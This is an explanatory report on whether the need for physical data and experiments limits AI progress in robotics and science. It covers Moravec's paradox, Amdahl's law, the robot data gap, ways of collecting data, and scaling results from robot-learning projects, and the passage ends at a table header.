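# Physical embodiment and real-world data as possible limits on AI progress in robotics and science

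## What it means for the physical world to limit AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced fastest on work that can be done entirely on a computer. A program that plays chess or writes software learns from games and code that are already digital or that it can generate itself, and another program can check its answers within seconds. Robotics and the laboratory sciences rarely have both advantages. Someone has to record a robot's movements before a model can learn from them, and a chemist with a promising molecule still has to make and test it.

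A physical bottleneck is a step that requires matter, bodies or elapsed time and limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the computing steps become. Researchers disagree about how much such steps will slow AI, partly because they use the same term for three different claims.

### Three different claims

One claim is that robots must be trained on physical data to become capable. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) points out that most foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses) learned from internet material that did not come from physical interaction. Part of the bottleneck has therefore moved from the size of the models to the supply of well-documented physical experience. Such data is expensive to produce, but reusing it costs little, since a good recording of an arm opening a drawer can help train every robot of the same design.

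A separate claim is that science needs physical experiments to make discoveries, and needs new ones for each new question. A new drug candidate may behave in ways that no earlier experiment tested, so someone has to test it in the laboratory however well the AI system learned from past results. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) raises a version of this claim as a possibility, suggesting that AI may not quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning, because the available medical knowledge limits it, as it limits doctors.

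The most philosophical claim is that general AI needs a body to understand the world at all. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that a machine should be free to "roam the countryside" if it was to find things out for itself. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls the remark but concedes that language models became fluent without any of the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need.

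A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. Brooks grants the success of language models, yet he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to match people at manual work within decades. Narayanan doubts that AI will soon be superhuman at scientific research, but in the same essay he warns that counting on robotics to stay hard is false comfort. Evidence about robot hands therefore settles little about drug discovery, and evidence from either field does not settle what a language model understands.

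### How a model learns

A model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers give it an example input, compare its output with the correct one, and change the numbers slightly to shrink the difference. Then they repeat this with the next example. As the newsletter Construction Physics explains, any existing text can be used for training. The model is given the beginning of a passage and predicts what comes next, and the rest of the passage provides the correct answer. One passage therefore yields many examples, and nobody has to label them.

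In robotics, engineers usually train a policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that nearly all policies output a position, such as a set of joint angles, typically between five and fifty times a second, and leave the motor controllers to turn that position into force. Engineers train the policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of a task being done, with the movements needed to imitate it. In this method, called imitation learning, the policy receives the camera images and joint readings from one moment of a demonstration and predicts the next movement, and the training program compares that prediction with the movement the demonstrator made.

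*LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source software library for robot learning, mentions two practical advantages of imitation. Engineers do not have to express success as a numerical score, and the robot runs less risk than it would by exploring on its own. However, small errors compound as the robot drifts into situations that no demonstration covered, and at best the policy performs as well as its demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) set out to overcome this second limit in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*.

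They get past it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ gives the probability of each action $a_t$ given the observation $o_t$ at moment $t$. The policy acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. If $r_t$ is the score, or reward, at moment $t$, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t r_t]$.

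In a method developed by Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, a robot attempts a task, people judge each attempt, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how far the robot still is from success. An action counts as good if it leaves the robot closer to success than predicted. The policy, which is the network that controls the robot, then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with each action labeled by whether it was good. A computer can play and score a board game in a fraction of a second, but a robot learning to fold shirts has to go through the physical motions on every attempt, which takes much longer.

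Engineers usually divide training into two stages: pre-training on broad data, then post-training for a particular robot, task or style of instruction. The robot model in *$\pi_0$* (2024) was pre-trained on data from seven robot configurations performing 68 tasks, together with a shared dataset from 22 robots. This base model could follow instructions and do many things at a rudimentary level. Post-training on carefully selected recordings then adapted it to harder jobs such as folding laundry. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) describes its successor, which the developers post-trained for housework, keeping only successful recordings below a fixed length.

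### Why text was a special case

Robotics has no public stock of data comparable to the text on the internet, which people had written for their own reasons and which cost almost nothing to copy. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Construction Physics, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the total stock of good, accessible text was around 300 trillion tokens, about a thousand times what GPT-3 learned from.

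Text had another, less obvious advantage. The internet is an enormous record of people doing what a language model does, which is write the next word. Robots have to move, and online video of people moving is the obvious substitute for robot data, but *RDT2* (2026) notes that it lacks the action labels that ordinary policy training requires. A clip of a hand turning a key shows the key turning, but doesn't record the joint angles or how hard the fingers pressed. In an interview with The Robot Report, the roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the resulting shortage a 100,000-year data gap.

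More data alone may not be enough to make robots as adaptable as people. Zhang and Deng observe that policies trained on over a million recordings from dozens of robots still fail with an unfamiliar drawer, while a seven-year-old can manage one with only seven years of experience in one body. They conclude that the difference lies in how the nervous system is organised, and they offer their proposed designs as hypotheses to be tested. The comparison does not show that robots could do without physical data, but it suggests that the amount they need depends on the learner's design, so the amount they use today is a poor guide to how much they will always need.

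### Moravec's paradox

Robots lagged behind reasoning programs long before anyone trained models on the internet. The best-known description of this pattern, called Moravec's paradox, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that computers can fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is difficult or impossible for them to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about.

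His evidence was the history of his own field. By 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts that the reasoning programs then performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By the time he wrote this, Carnegie Mellon had built chess computers of grandmaster strength, but a robot to move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

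Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old and people are not, in absolute terms, very good at it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this is only partly right, because communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that evolution heavily refines only skills that are both old and important to survival. He adds that the human genome, at around three billion base pairs, is far too small to store the brain's learned connections, so evolution must have refined the way the brain learns. On that account, AI starts with worse learning methods for movement and has to make up the difference with data, as it was able to do for language. Erdil also explains that the pattern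 seems paradoxical because people judge a task's difficulty by how much individuals differ at it, so walking and grasping look easy because nearly everyone can do them.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither group interesting and leave both out, so the remaining tasks make it appear that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. These objections seriously weaken the paradox as a forecasting rule. The historical observation about robots still stands, but a gap that has lasted fifty years can close quickly if its cause goes away.

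### The forms a physical bottleneck takes

Missing data is the kind of limit that roboticists complain about most. Millions of people button a shirt every morning, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard their fingertips press. Speech and images had long traditions of data collection, but Fortune (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that "we do not have such a tradition for touch data", even though a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone.

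Elapsed time is the plainest. Bread dough needs its hour to rise, whether the baker planned the loaf in a minute or a month.

Cost limits how many attempts anyone can make. A driving lesson occupies a car and an instructor. Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while a computer records its sensor readings and movements, occupies a robot and an operator. Expense is probably the biggest drawback of teleoperation, according to Construction Physics.

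Hands-on skill is knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. A plumber can feel that a corroded joint is about to give way, but an apprentice will not learn this from the manual, and neither will an AI model trained on every manual in print.

The need to check results can also limit progress. A roofer finds out whether a repair has worked when it next rains. Narayanan suggests that checking may limit reasoning in general: chess programs became strong because each game gave quick, accurate feedback, and there is no similar way to grade millions of legal arguments. Much of experimental science consists of checking results through tests on cells, materials or patients.

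Money relieves some of these limits more readily than others. A rich company can hire a thousand operators to record the missing robot data. A lab that buys more equipment can run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes just as long.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering shows how much one slow step matters. Gene Amdahl of IBM was arguing in 1967 against the idea that many processors working side by side would deliver almost unlimited speed. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much. He made the argument in words. The usual formula is

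$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

where $p$ is the share of the original time that someone speeds up, $s$ is the factor by which that part gets faster, and $S$ is the speed-up of the whole. As $s$ grows without limit, $p/s$ shrinks to nothing and $S$ approaches $1/(1-p)$.

In a hypothetical 100-day research project, thinking (reading, planning and analysis) takes 60 days and bench work takes the other 40, with no overlap. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the fraction of the project it speeds up is $p = 0.6$.

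| Thinking becomes | Days of thinking | Days at the bench | Whole project becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 30 | 40 | 1.43 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 6 | 40 | 2.17 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 | 40 | 2.46 times faster |
| unlimited | 0 | 40 | 2.5 times faster |

Making thought ten times faster brings most of the benefit. Even infinitely fast thought would only raise the project's overall speedup from 2.17 times to 2.5 times. Economists use similar reasoning to study what limits a whole economy, looking at weak links, which are necessary inputs that other inputs replace poorly.

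The law assumes that the 40 days at the bench are fixed, and every way around a physical bottleneck works by reducing that time. If a simulation replaces half of the experiments, or better planning makes half of them unnecessary, 20 days remain and the maximum speedup rises from 2.5 to 5 times. Faster laboratory machines have the same effect. Bench time can also increase, since a system that produces ten times as many plausible ideas may leave the laboratory with far more to test.

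*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) challenged the assumption differently. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors. With sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, Amdahl's formula would allow speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021. The results differed because people with a bigger computer normally run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the old problem faster, and the sequential part hardly grows.

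Applied to the research project, this means keeping all 100 days. At ten times the speed, 60 days of thinking accomplish what once took 600. With the 40 bench days, the project now includes what would once have been 640 days of work, 6.4 times as much as before. That multiple grows without limit as thinking gets faster. But the experiments still take 40 days, and all of the extra work is thinking, so it is worth having only if the same experiments can support better conclusions.

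## How much data robots need and how it is collected

Ken Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap is the best-known estimate of how much data robots lack. Companies train large vision-language models on text and images from the internet. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view this training data. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

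Goldberg did not print the steps of the calculation, but they are easy to rebuild. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. An hour of reading then covers

$$300 \times 60 \times 1.3 = 23{,}400 \text{ tokens}$$

At that speed, 20 trillion tokens would take about 855 million hours to read, or 97,500 years without sleep. According to Construction Physics, the largest current models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is about right for a recent model. It would have been far too high for GPT-3, whose 300 billion training tokens would take less than 1,500 years to read.

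### Hours of reading and hours of movement

The comparison treats an hour of reading and an hour of movement as equal, though there is no strong reason to think they are. At ten camera frames a second, an hour of robot recording contains 36,000 frames. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a newsletter essay, counts each frame as one useful token, because consecutive frames are nearly identical while text is dense with meaning. On that count, an hour of movement is worth about an hour and a half of reading. But a model converts each image into at least hundreds of tokens, and if all of them were useful, the hour would be worth more than 150 hours of reading. The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about how much a model learns from each frame.

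The essay estimates how long it would take to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. One robot recording day and night would need over 6,000 years, or 70,000 after a generous allowance for wasted time. The author then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for the help from simulation, and by another ten for human video, to get 0.7 years. Dividing by the number of robots is sound if they all do different things. Both factors of ten are guesses, and the author admits that the savings might overlap instead of multiplying.

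Whether robots need as much data as language models is also in dispute. In the interview that The Robot Report published, Goldberg said that they will need much more, because he considers robots harder to train. But a robot model can start with knowledge learned from other kinds of data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a robot model built on a vision-language model, so it had already learned from pictures and text what a mug looks like before it was trained on any recordings of movement. The robotics company Generalist instead trains about 99% of its model GEN-1 from scratch, and calls vision-language training a "crutch" for developers who don't have enough robot data. The two approaches are compatible, because knowledge from pictures and text helps most when recordings of movement are scarce. However, that knowledge is about objects and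 words, and includes little about how hard to squeeze.

### Teleoperation

Teleoperation produces the data closest to what a policy needs, because the recording comes from the robot itself. In *RoboDojo* (2026), an operator moves a "leader" arm and a "follower" robot of the same design copies the movement. A computer stores the robot's state and the images from three cameras, one at the head and one on each wrist, 25 times a second. Four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, and the team inspected every recording by hand. The 1,800 demonstrations total 17.91 hours, an average of about 36 seconds each.

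The main thing teleoperation loses is touch, since operators often cannot feel what the robot is holding. Generalist says that delays and a poor view of the work also make teleoperated movements slower and less fluid, and a policy that imitates them will learn the hesitation too. Extra sensors can recover some of what cameras miss. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* describes RH20T, a dataset that records force, sound and touch in more than 110,000 sequences so that a model can learn when contact begins and how it changes.

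Teleoperation is also slow and expensive. Eight hours of work yield at most eight hours of data, and *Construction Physics* reports that only a fraction of it is useful. *It Can Think* guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year would cost about $1 billion, or $1 million per robot-year. At that price, Goldberg's 100,000 years would cost $100 billion.

The researcher Karl Pertsch told Davison that around 2023 the largest robot datasets in research held a few tens of hours. He and others at 21 institutions then pooled their recordings into Open X-Embodiment, which has about 2,000 hours. The largest open teleoperation dataset is now ABC-130K, which has 3,553 hours of an inexpensive two-armed robot doing 195 tasks. Allshire, Singh and colleagues released it in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), where they point out that Open X-Embodiment is hard to use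 because its quality varies widely and its labels are noisy. Pooling also doesn't produce very much data. *MM-ABC* (2026) combined 12 datasets from 17 types of robot and had 5,166 hours after cleaning.

### Handheld grippers and wearable devices

A cheaper method collects data without a robot. People do ordinary tasks while holding a gripper like a robot's, fitted with sensors that record video, the gripper's path and how far its fingers are open. A common design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI).

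It is difficult to know exactly where the gripper is. Standard UMI devices estimate its position by tracking how the view from their own cameras shifts. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) instead used an external motion-capture system, which locates the gripper to within a millimetre, and sensors in the gripper's joints to measure how far it was open. This setup produced more than 10,000 hours of data, but external tracking works only where someone has installed it. Xiaomi's collectors took UMI grippers into homes, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces, and recorded over 100,000 hours. Labeling that much by hand would have been impractical, so the company had a vision-language model describe what changed in each short clip, which took about two weeks.

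Generalist uses what it calls "data hands", which the press report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers that capture small movements and images. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* put the company's collection at 270,000 hours in November 2025, and by April 2026 the total had passed half a million. Other wearable kits leave the fingers free. The one in *World In Your Hands* (2025) records depth, hand position and wrist path, with an accuracy of about a centimetre.

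None of these devices records a robot's joint angles or how hard its motors are working. They can also record movements that a particular robot may be unable to make, since a person can twist an arm into a cupboard where a robot's elbow would hit the door.

### First-person video

The simplest equipment for collecting data is a head-mounted camera. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that Micro1, a data company, pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to film their chores and receives more than 160,000 hours of footage from them a month. Arian Sadeghi, the company's head of robotics data, says that robots will need "probably billions of hours", though his company sells this footage. The founder of another supplier, Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage he receives is usable.

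Paxton (2026) says in *Ep#102* that the method is popular because the video is cheap, covers the breadth of human tasks, and shows real physics. *Egocentric-100K*, a dataset from the company Build AI, contains 100,405 hours of manual labor, with an average of only seven hours per worker, so it shows many different people's hands. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Build AI had reached roughly a million hours by April 2026. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims to have trained a model on over a million hours of first-person video.

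Goldberg considered video a poor source. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but recovering precise finger movements from flat images is so hard that he did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. The newer collections partly avoid this problem by tracking people's hands as well as filming them. Lightwheel's *EgoSuite-Open100K* and NVIDIA's Human-1M, for instance, pair video with the position of the hands in three dimensions. O'Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that video of human hands still does not record touch, joint torques (turning forces) or the limits of any specific robot's motors. Goldberg also warns, in discussing simulators, that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

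### Turning human movement into robot movement

A human arm and a robot arm have different joints, so copying joint angles from one to the other would not work. Developers copy the path of the hand or gripper instead. Xiaomi expresses each arm movement as

$$a_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,\hat{T}_{t+i}$$

where $T_t$ is the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) at moment $t$, and $\hat{T}_{t+i}$ is the pose it should reach $i$ steps later. Multiplying by the inverse, $T_t^{-1}$, restates the target from the gripper's own point of view. If a forward-facing gripper is 40 cm from the robot's base and should be at 45 cm, the action is "5 cm forward", and it is the same action when a person is holding the gripper.

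Xiaomi also aligns the axes of all its devices, so that "forward" means the same direction on each. A handheld gripper provides no data for the wheels or waist that some robots have, so the training program skips those parts of the action when it calculates the error. A controller on the robot finds joint angles that bring the robot's own gripper to the target.

Video of bare hands takes more work to use. The camera moves with the wearer's head, so developers use head tracking to separate the hand's motion from the camera's. They then have to map five fingers onto the robot's gripper, a step called retargeting.

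Developers still need some robot data. After pre-training on gripper data, Xiaomi post-trained its model on about 10,000 hours of recordings, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots. Generalist says that GEN-1, which was pre-trained without robot data, needed about one hour of it for each task in its published results.

### Robots practising alone

A robot can also generate data by trying tasks itself. Around 2016 Google ran what Construction Physics calls an "arm farm", a row of robot arms that repeatedly reached for objects while a program scored whether each had grasped something. This method records real robots, including their failures, without a human operator. But a robot that rarely succeeds at first has little to learn from. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot needed 50 hours of training to learn to hammer a nail, even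 with hints, but only about six hours after 25 human demonstrations.

Robots therefore usually practise a task after people have demonstrated it. The robots in *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) improved by real-world trial and error, but they started from 8.5 hours of demonstrations for putting earbuds in a case and 10.7 hours for sorting LEGO bricks. Robots in commercial use can record far more data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has 22 years of package-sorting data. But robots can only collect data this way once they work well enough for customers to use them, and the data is mostly of one task.

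### How large the datasets have become

| Date | Dataset or owner | Hours | Robot in the recordings? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000 | Yes | Davison |
| 2024 | Physical Intelligence, for $\pi_0$ | about 10,000 | Yes | It Can Think |
| 2025 | Scale AI | over 100,000 | Yes, at least in part | Davison |
| Nov 2025 | Generalist, for GEN-0 | 270,000 | No | Generalist |
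| Dec 2025 | Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | No | *Egocentric-100K* |
| Apr 2026 | Generalist, for GEN-1 | over 500,000 | No | Generalist |
| Apr 2026 | Build AI | about 1,000,000 | No | Labellerr |
| Jun 2026 | ABC-130K | 3,553 | Yes | Allshire and colleagues |
| Jul 2026 | Xiaomi, pre-training | over 100,000 | No | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| Jul 2026 | Xiaomi, own robots | over 7,200 | Yes | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
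| Aug 2026 | Dyna Robotics | over 1,000,000 | No | Dyna Robotics |
| Sep 2026 | EgoSuite-Open100K | about 100,000 | No | Paxton |
| Nov 2026 | NVIDIA Human-1M | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 are open | No | O’Shei |

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot check the private collections. Every owner in the table with more than about 10,000 hours got them by recording people, except Scale AI, which uses both teleoperators and autonomous robots. Ten thousand hours is a little over a year, so Goldberg's "one year" still describes most robot datasets fairly well, though a million hours of human recordings is 114 years.

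### How long the gap would take to close

Suppose that an hour counts the same with or without a robot in it. Half a million hours is then about 57 years. Goldberg's 100,000 years is 876.6 million hours, and the number of doublings between the two is

$$\log_2\frac{876{,}600{,}000}{500{,}000} \approx 10.8$$

The date at which a collection like Generalist's would reach that size depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of growth.

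| Growth from April 2026 | Time needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 6 months | 5.4 years | 2031 |
| Doubling every 12 months | 10.8 years | 2037 |
| Doubling every 24 months | 21.6 years | 2047 |
| A steady 10,000 hours a week | about 1,680 years | about 3700 |

Datasets for language models have doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Construction Physics. Generalist's dataset appears to have grown about as fast, from 270,000 hours to half a million in five months. But the company said in November that it was collecting over 10,000 hours a week, and 22 weeks at that steady pace would add 220,000 hours, nearly all of the increase. Two figures are not enough to tell whether the growth is exponential or linear, and projections of how long collection will take differ by more than 1,600 years depending on which it is.

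Robot datasets may not keep doubling every six months, because someone has to perform each new hour of movement. At that rate, the last doubling would require 438 million hours in half a year, which is full-time work for about 420,000 people. If only half of the footage were usable, it would take twice as many people. Hiring a workforce of that size is conceivable, but would require someone to fund the wages.

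Repetition in the data is a harder problem than the number of people needed to collect it. The thousandth hour of towel folding teaches a model less than the first hour of changing a bicycle tire, so doubling the hours of data may not double its value. Xiaomi's developers complain that teleoperated data is highly redundant and covers a narrow range of tasks and places. Generalist found in its own experiments that quality and diversity mattered more than volume.

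The target may also be too high. GPT-3 was already a capable writer, and its training text would take about 13 million hours to read. Half a million hours of robot data would reach that total in fewer than five doublings, and Dyna Robotics says it is aiming for 10 million hours. If a robot model could become useful with as many hours of data as GPT-3 had, the gap might close within a few years, even at slower rates of growth. Nobody knows whether it could, because any conversion between hours of reading and hours of movement is still a guess.

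### What computing power shows

Models that control robots are trained with far less computing power than the largest language models, as would be expected if their developers are short of data. Epoch AI estimated the computation used to train 26 models that had controlled real robots handling objects, and fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the largest of their time. In August 2025 that trend was at about 1% of the trend for frontier models, the largest AI models in any field.

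Even the 1% figure overstates the computation devoted to robotics, because Epoch AI also counted the training of any language or vision model that a robot model was built on. Training NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 took about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations in all, but only about a sixth of them were specific to robots. That sixth was the largest robot-specific training effort that Epoch AI identified. The language model Grok 4 took around $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, about 5,000 times as many as the robot-specific part of GR00T-N1.5's training.

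Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train frontier models, so Epoch AI reasons that the gap is not due to a lack of chips or of willingness to use them. But the comparison cannot identify the cause. Epoch AI mentions limits in robot hardware as well as data, and its view that data is a key constraint comes from conversations with experts and public talks, not from the computing figures. A robot model also has to choose its movements several times a second, which favors small models however much data there is. The survey ended in July 2025, before Generalist, Xiaomi and Dyna Robotics announced their large data collections. If data was the obstacle, those companies should now be able to use much more computing power, and Epoch AI expects that progress could then speed up.

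### Is robotics still short of data?

Generalist titled a section of its November 2025 announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". In a later essay, the company dismissed worries about data scarcity as "not a long-term view".

Xiaomi's developers, by contrast, concluded that the volume of data was probably the main bottleneck. They trained models of three sizes on the same 20,000 hours of data, and also trained the middle-sized model on smaller portions of it. Adding data reduced the error more than enlarging the model did. However, the 20,000 hours were only a fifth of what Xiaomi had collected, so the test does not show what limits a company with half a million hours. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics still described recordings with robot actions as scarce, and presented human video as the way around that scarcity. All three companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions.

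Researchers disagree partly about what kind of data is missing. Pertsch, who helped to build Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that human data is "not a silver bullet", because models will still need a large amount of robot data to learn the details of fine control. University laboratories can't use Generalist's data, but they can download a few thousand hours of recordings of robots at work and many more of people's hands. Other roboticists doubt that any amount of data would be enough. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate in May 2025 over whether "data will solve robotics and automation", with continued reliance on explicit mathematical models as the alternative.

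Human recordings have ended the shortage of examples of hands at work, at least for the companies that own them. Whether they can replace robot data depends on how much robot data each new task still requires. Generalist measures its progress by that amount, and its long-term goal is for robots to do whole categories of unfamiliar tasks without any robot data from those tasks.

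## What robots gain from more real-world data

Collecting more recordings is worthwhile only if robots improve enough to justify the cost. Researchers estimate the improvement with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computing grows. In robotics, the error measured is usually prediction error, the gap between the policy's predicted movements and the demonstrator's on recordings not used in training.

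Generalist models the error as

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{a}$$

where $L$ is the error on a particular job after post-training, $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pre-training data, and $D_c$ and $a$ are constants that the company fits to its experiments. Multiplying the data by $k$ multiplies the error by $k^{-a}$. The error halves when $k^{-a} = 1/2$, which happens at

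$$k = 2^{1/a}$$

The amount of data needed to improve a model therefore depends heavily on $a$. Halving the error takes about 10 times as much data if $a$ is 0.3, and about 1,000 times as much if $a$ is 0.1. A company with half a million hours of data would need about 5 million hours in the first case and about 500 million in the second. Generalist uses the formula for planning, for instance to estimate how well a model would handle clothes after pre-training on a billion movement sequences.

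Other groups have fitted a slightly different curve. *EgoScale* (2026) describes models that learned from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person human video. Their prediction error fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of the hours, so each doubling of the data removed the same amount of error instead of the same percentage. *UniWAM* (2026) reports a similar line between 250 and 5,000 hours, and adds that human video began to help only once the training data reached 1,000 hours. The two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart over ranges this short. They diverge on larger datasets, and the straight line eventually reaches zero error, which is impossible. Neither curve can be safely extrapolated to a dataset a hundred times larger than the ones tested.

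### Xiaomi's test in unfamiliar rooms

Customers care whether a robot will put the shoes away, which prediction error doesn't measure. In July 2026, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* measured both prediction error and success at such tasks. The developers pre-trained copies of a model with about 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper data. Another copy had no pre-training on movement. They then post-trained every copy in the same way on the same robot data, and had robots store shoes, pack a bag, organize a table and tidy a sofa. The post-training data included these four tasks, but the rooms and objects in the test were new.

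The copy without movement pre-training succeeded in 26% of attempts. An eighth of the gripper data, about 2,500 hours, raised that to 53%, and all 20,000 hours raised it to 75%. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added only 6 points. Xiaomi's developers say performance shows no sign of saturating but acknowledge that the gains are shrinking.

The effect of the extra data is clearer in the failure rate, which fell from 47% to 25% between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, or by roughly a fifth with each doubling. This matches a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. If the trend continued, halving the failures again would take around 200,000 hours, and a 99% success rate would take around 900 million hours, close to Goldberg's 100,000 years. That projection extends far beyond the data and rests on only four tasks. Even the 6-point gain is uncertain, because a test with 100 attempts per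 model would often show a difference of that size by chance. But the arithmetic explains why few developers expect to reach high reliability through more data alone.

The gains were uneven. On shoe storage, a task with a lot of contact between gripper and object, the robot never succeeded without movement pre-training, while the copy trained on all the data succeeded 75% of the time. Overall success on real robots also rose with model size, from 61% at 2.6 billion parameters to 75% at 5 billion and 79% at 10.5 billion. The 4-point gain from the last increase in size was not much smaller than the gain from the last doubling of the data, although Xiaomi had concluded from prediction error that data mattered much more than model size.

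Pre-training also reduced the data needed for new tasks. The developers fine-tuned the model on 36 hours of recordings covering four jobs that were missing from their own robot data, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine. It succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 after training on the same recordings. Each model attempted each job only ten times.

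Xiaomi's model scored much lower on harder public tests. In RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it completed 57.4% of its attempts at the 50 evaluation tasks. RoboDojo's simulated tasks cover precise work, long sequences of steps, memory and open-ended instructions. The model completed 13.93% of attempts on these tasks and scored 20.07 when partial progress counted. Its success rate on open-ended instructions was under 4%. These were the best results in Xiaomi's comparison, and the previous best on RoboDojo was 8.8%. Some of the difficulty may come from moving a model trained mostly on real camera images into a simulator, but other models in the comparison faced the same problem.

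### Why the curves differ between projects

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success kept rising as its developers increased the robot data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, which agrees with Xiaomi's results. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) covers a wider range of dataset sizes and reports slower progress. Across a broad set of skills tested in unfamiliar conditions, success rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of training data to 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. A hundred times as much data reduced failures from about 83% to 56%, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of only about 0.09. The developers did not give each model the same amount of computing, so some of the improvement may not be due to the data.

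More data did not help robots work a zip. They failed in all 240 attempts, across four dataset sizes and two types of robot. The average success rate across tasks can rise steadily while robots still fail every attempt at a task customers need.

How developers label data may matter as much as how much they have. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the amount of human video. When the labels recorded hand motion, success on three real-robot tasks rose from 55% with no video to 75% with 3,000 hours, then fell back to 55% with 5,000. When the labels were "latent actions", which are codes that a model infers from the changes between video frames, success rose to 80% at 3,000 hours and 85% at 5,000. Each task had only 20 attempts per model, and scores on individual tasks varied widely, so the exact shape of either curve is doubtful, but the gap between the two kinds of label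 reached 30 points at 5,000 hours.

### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Model size can also affect whether extra data is useful. Generalist pre-trained versions of GEN-0 with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured their prediction error on a long, held-out task. The 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, an effect the company calls ossification, while the larger models continued to improve. Researchers had seen the same effect in language models with about 10 million parameters. Generalist suggests that models need to be larger to benefit from a large dataset when learning physical skills than when learning language. This would fit Moravec's paradox, but one company's results on its own data are weak evidence for the claim.

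Generalist then post-trained GEN-0 on 16 sets of tasks and found that more pre-training reduced the error on all of them. Blind comparisons on real robots confirmed the trend. The improvement was large when the robot had only 5.6 hours of task data, but the highest success rates, up to 99%, came from combining all the pre-training data with more than 550 hours of task data.

GEN-1, which the company announced in April 2026, needed far less. Generalist reports the following success rates, with about one hour of robot data per task for GEN-1:

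| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
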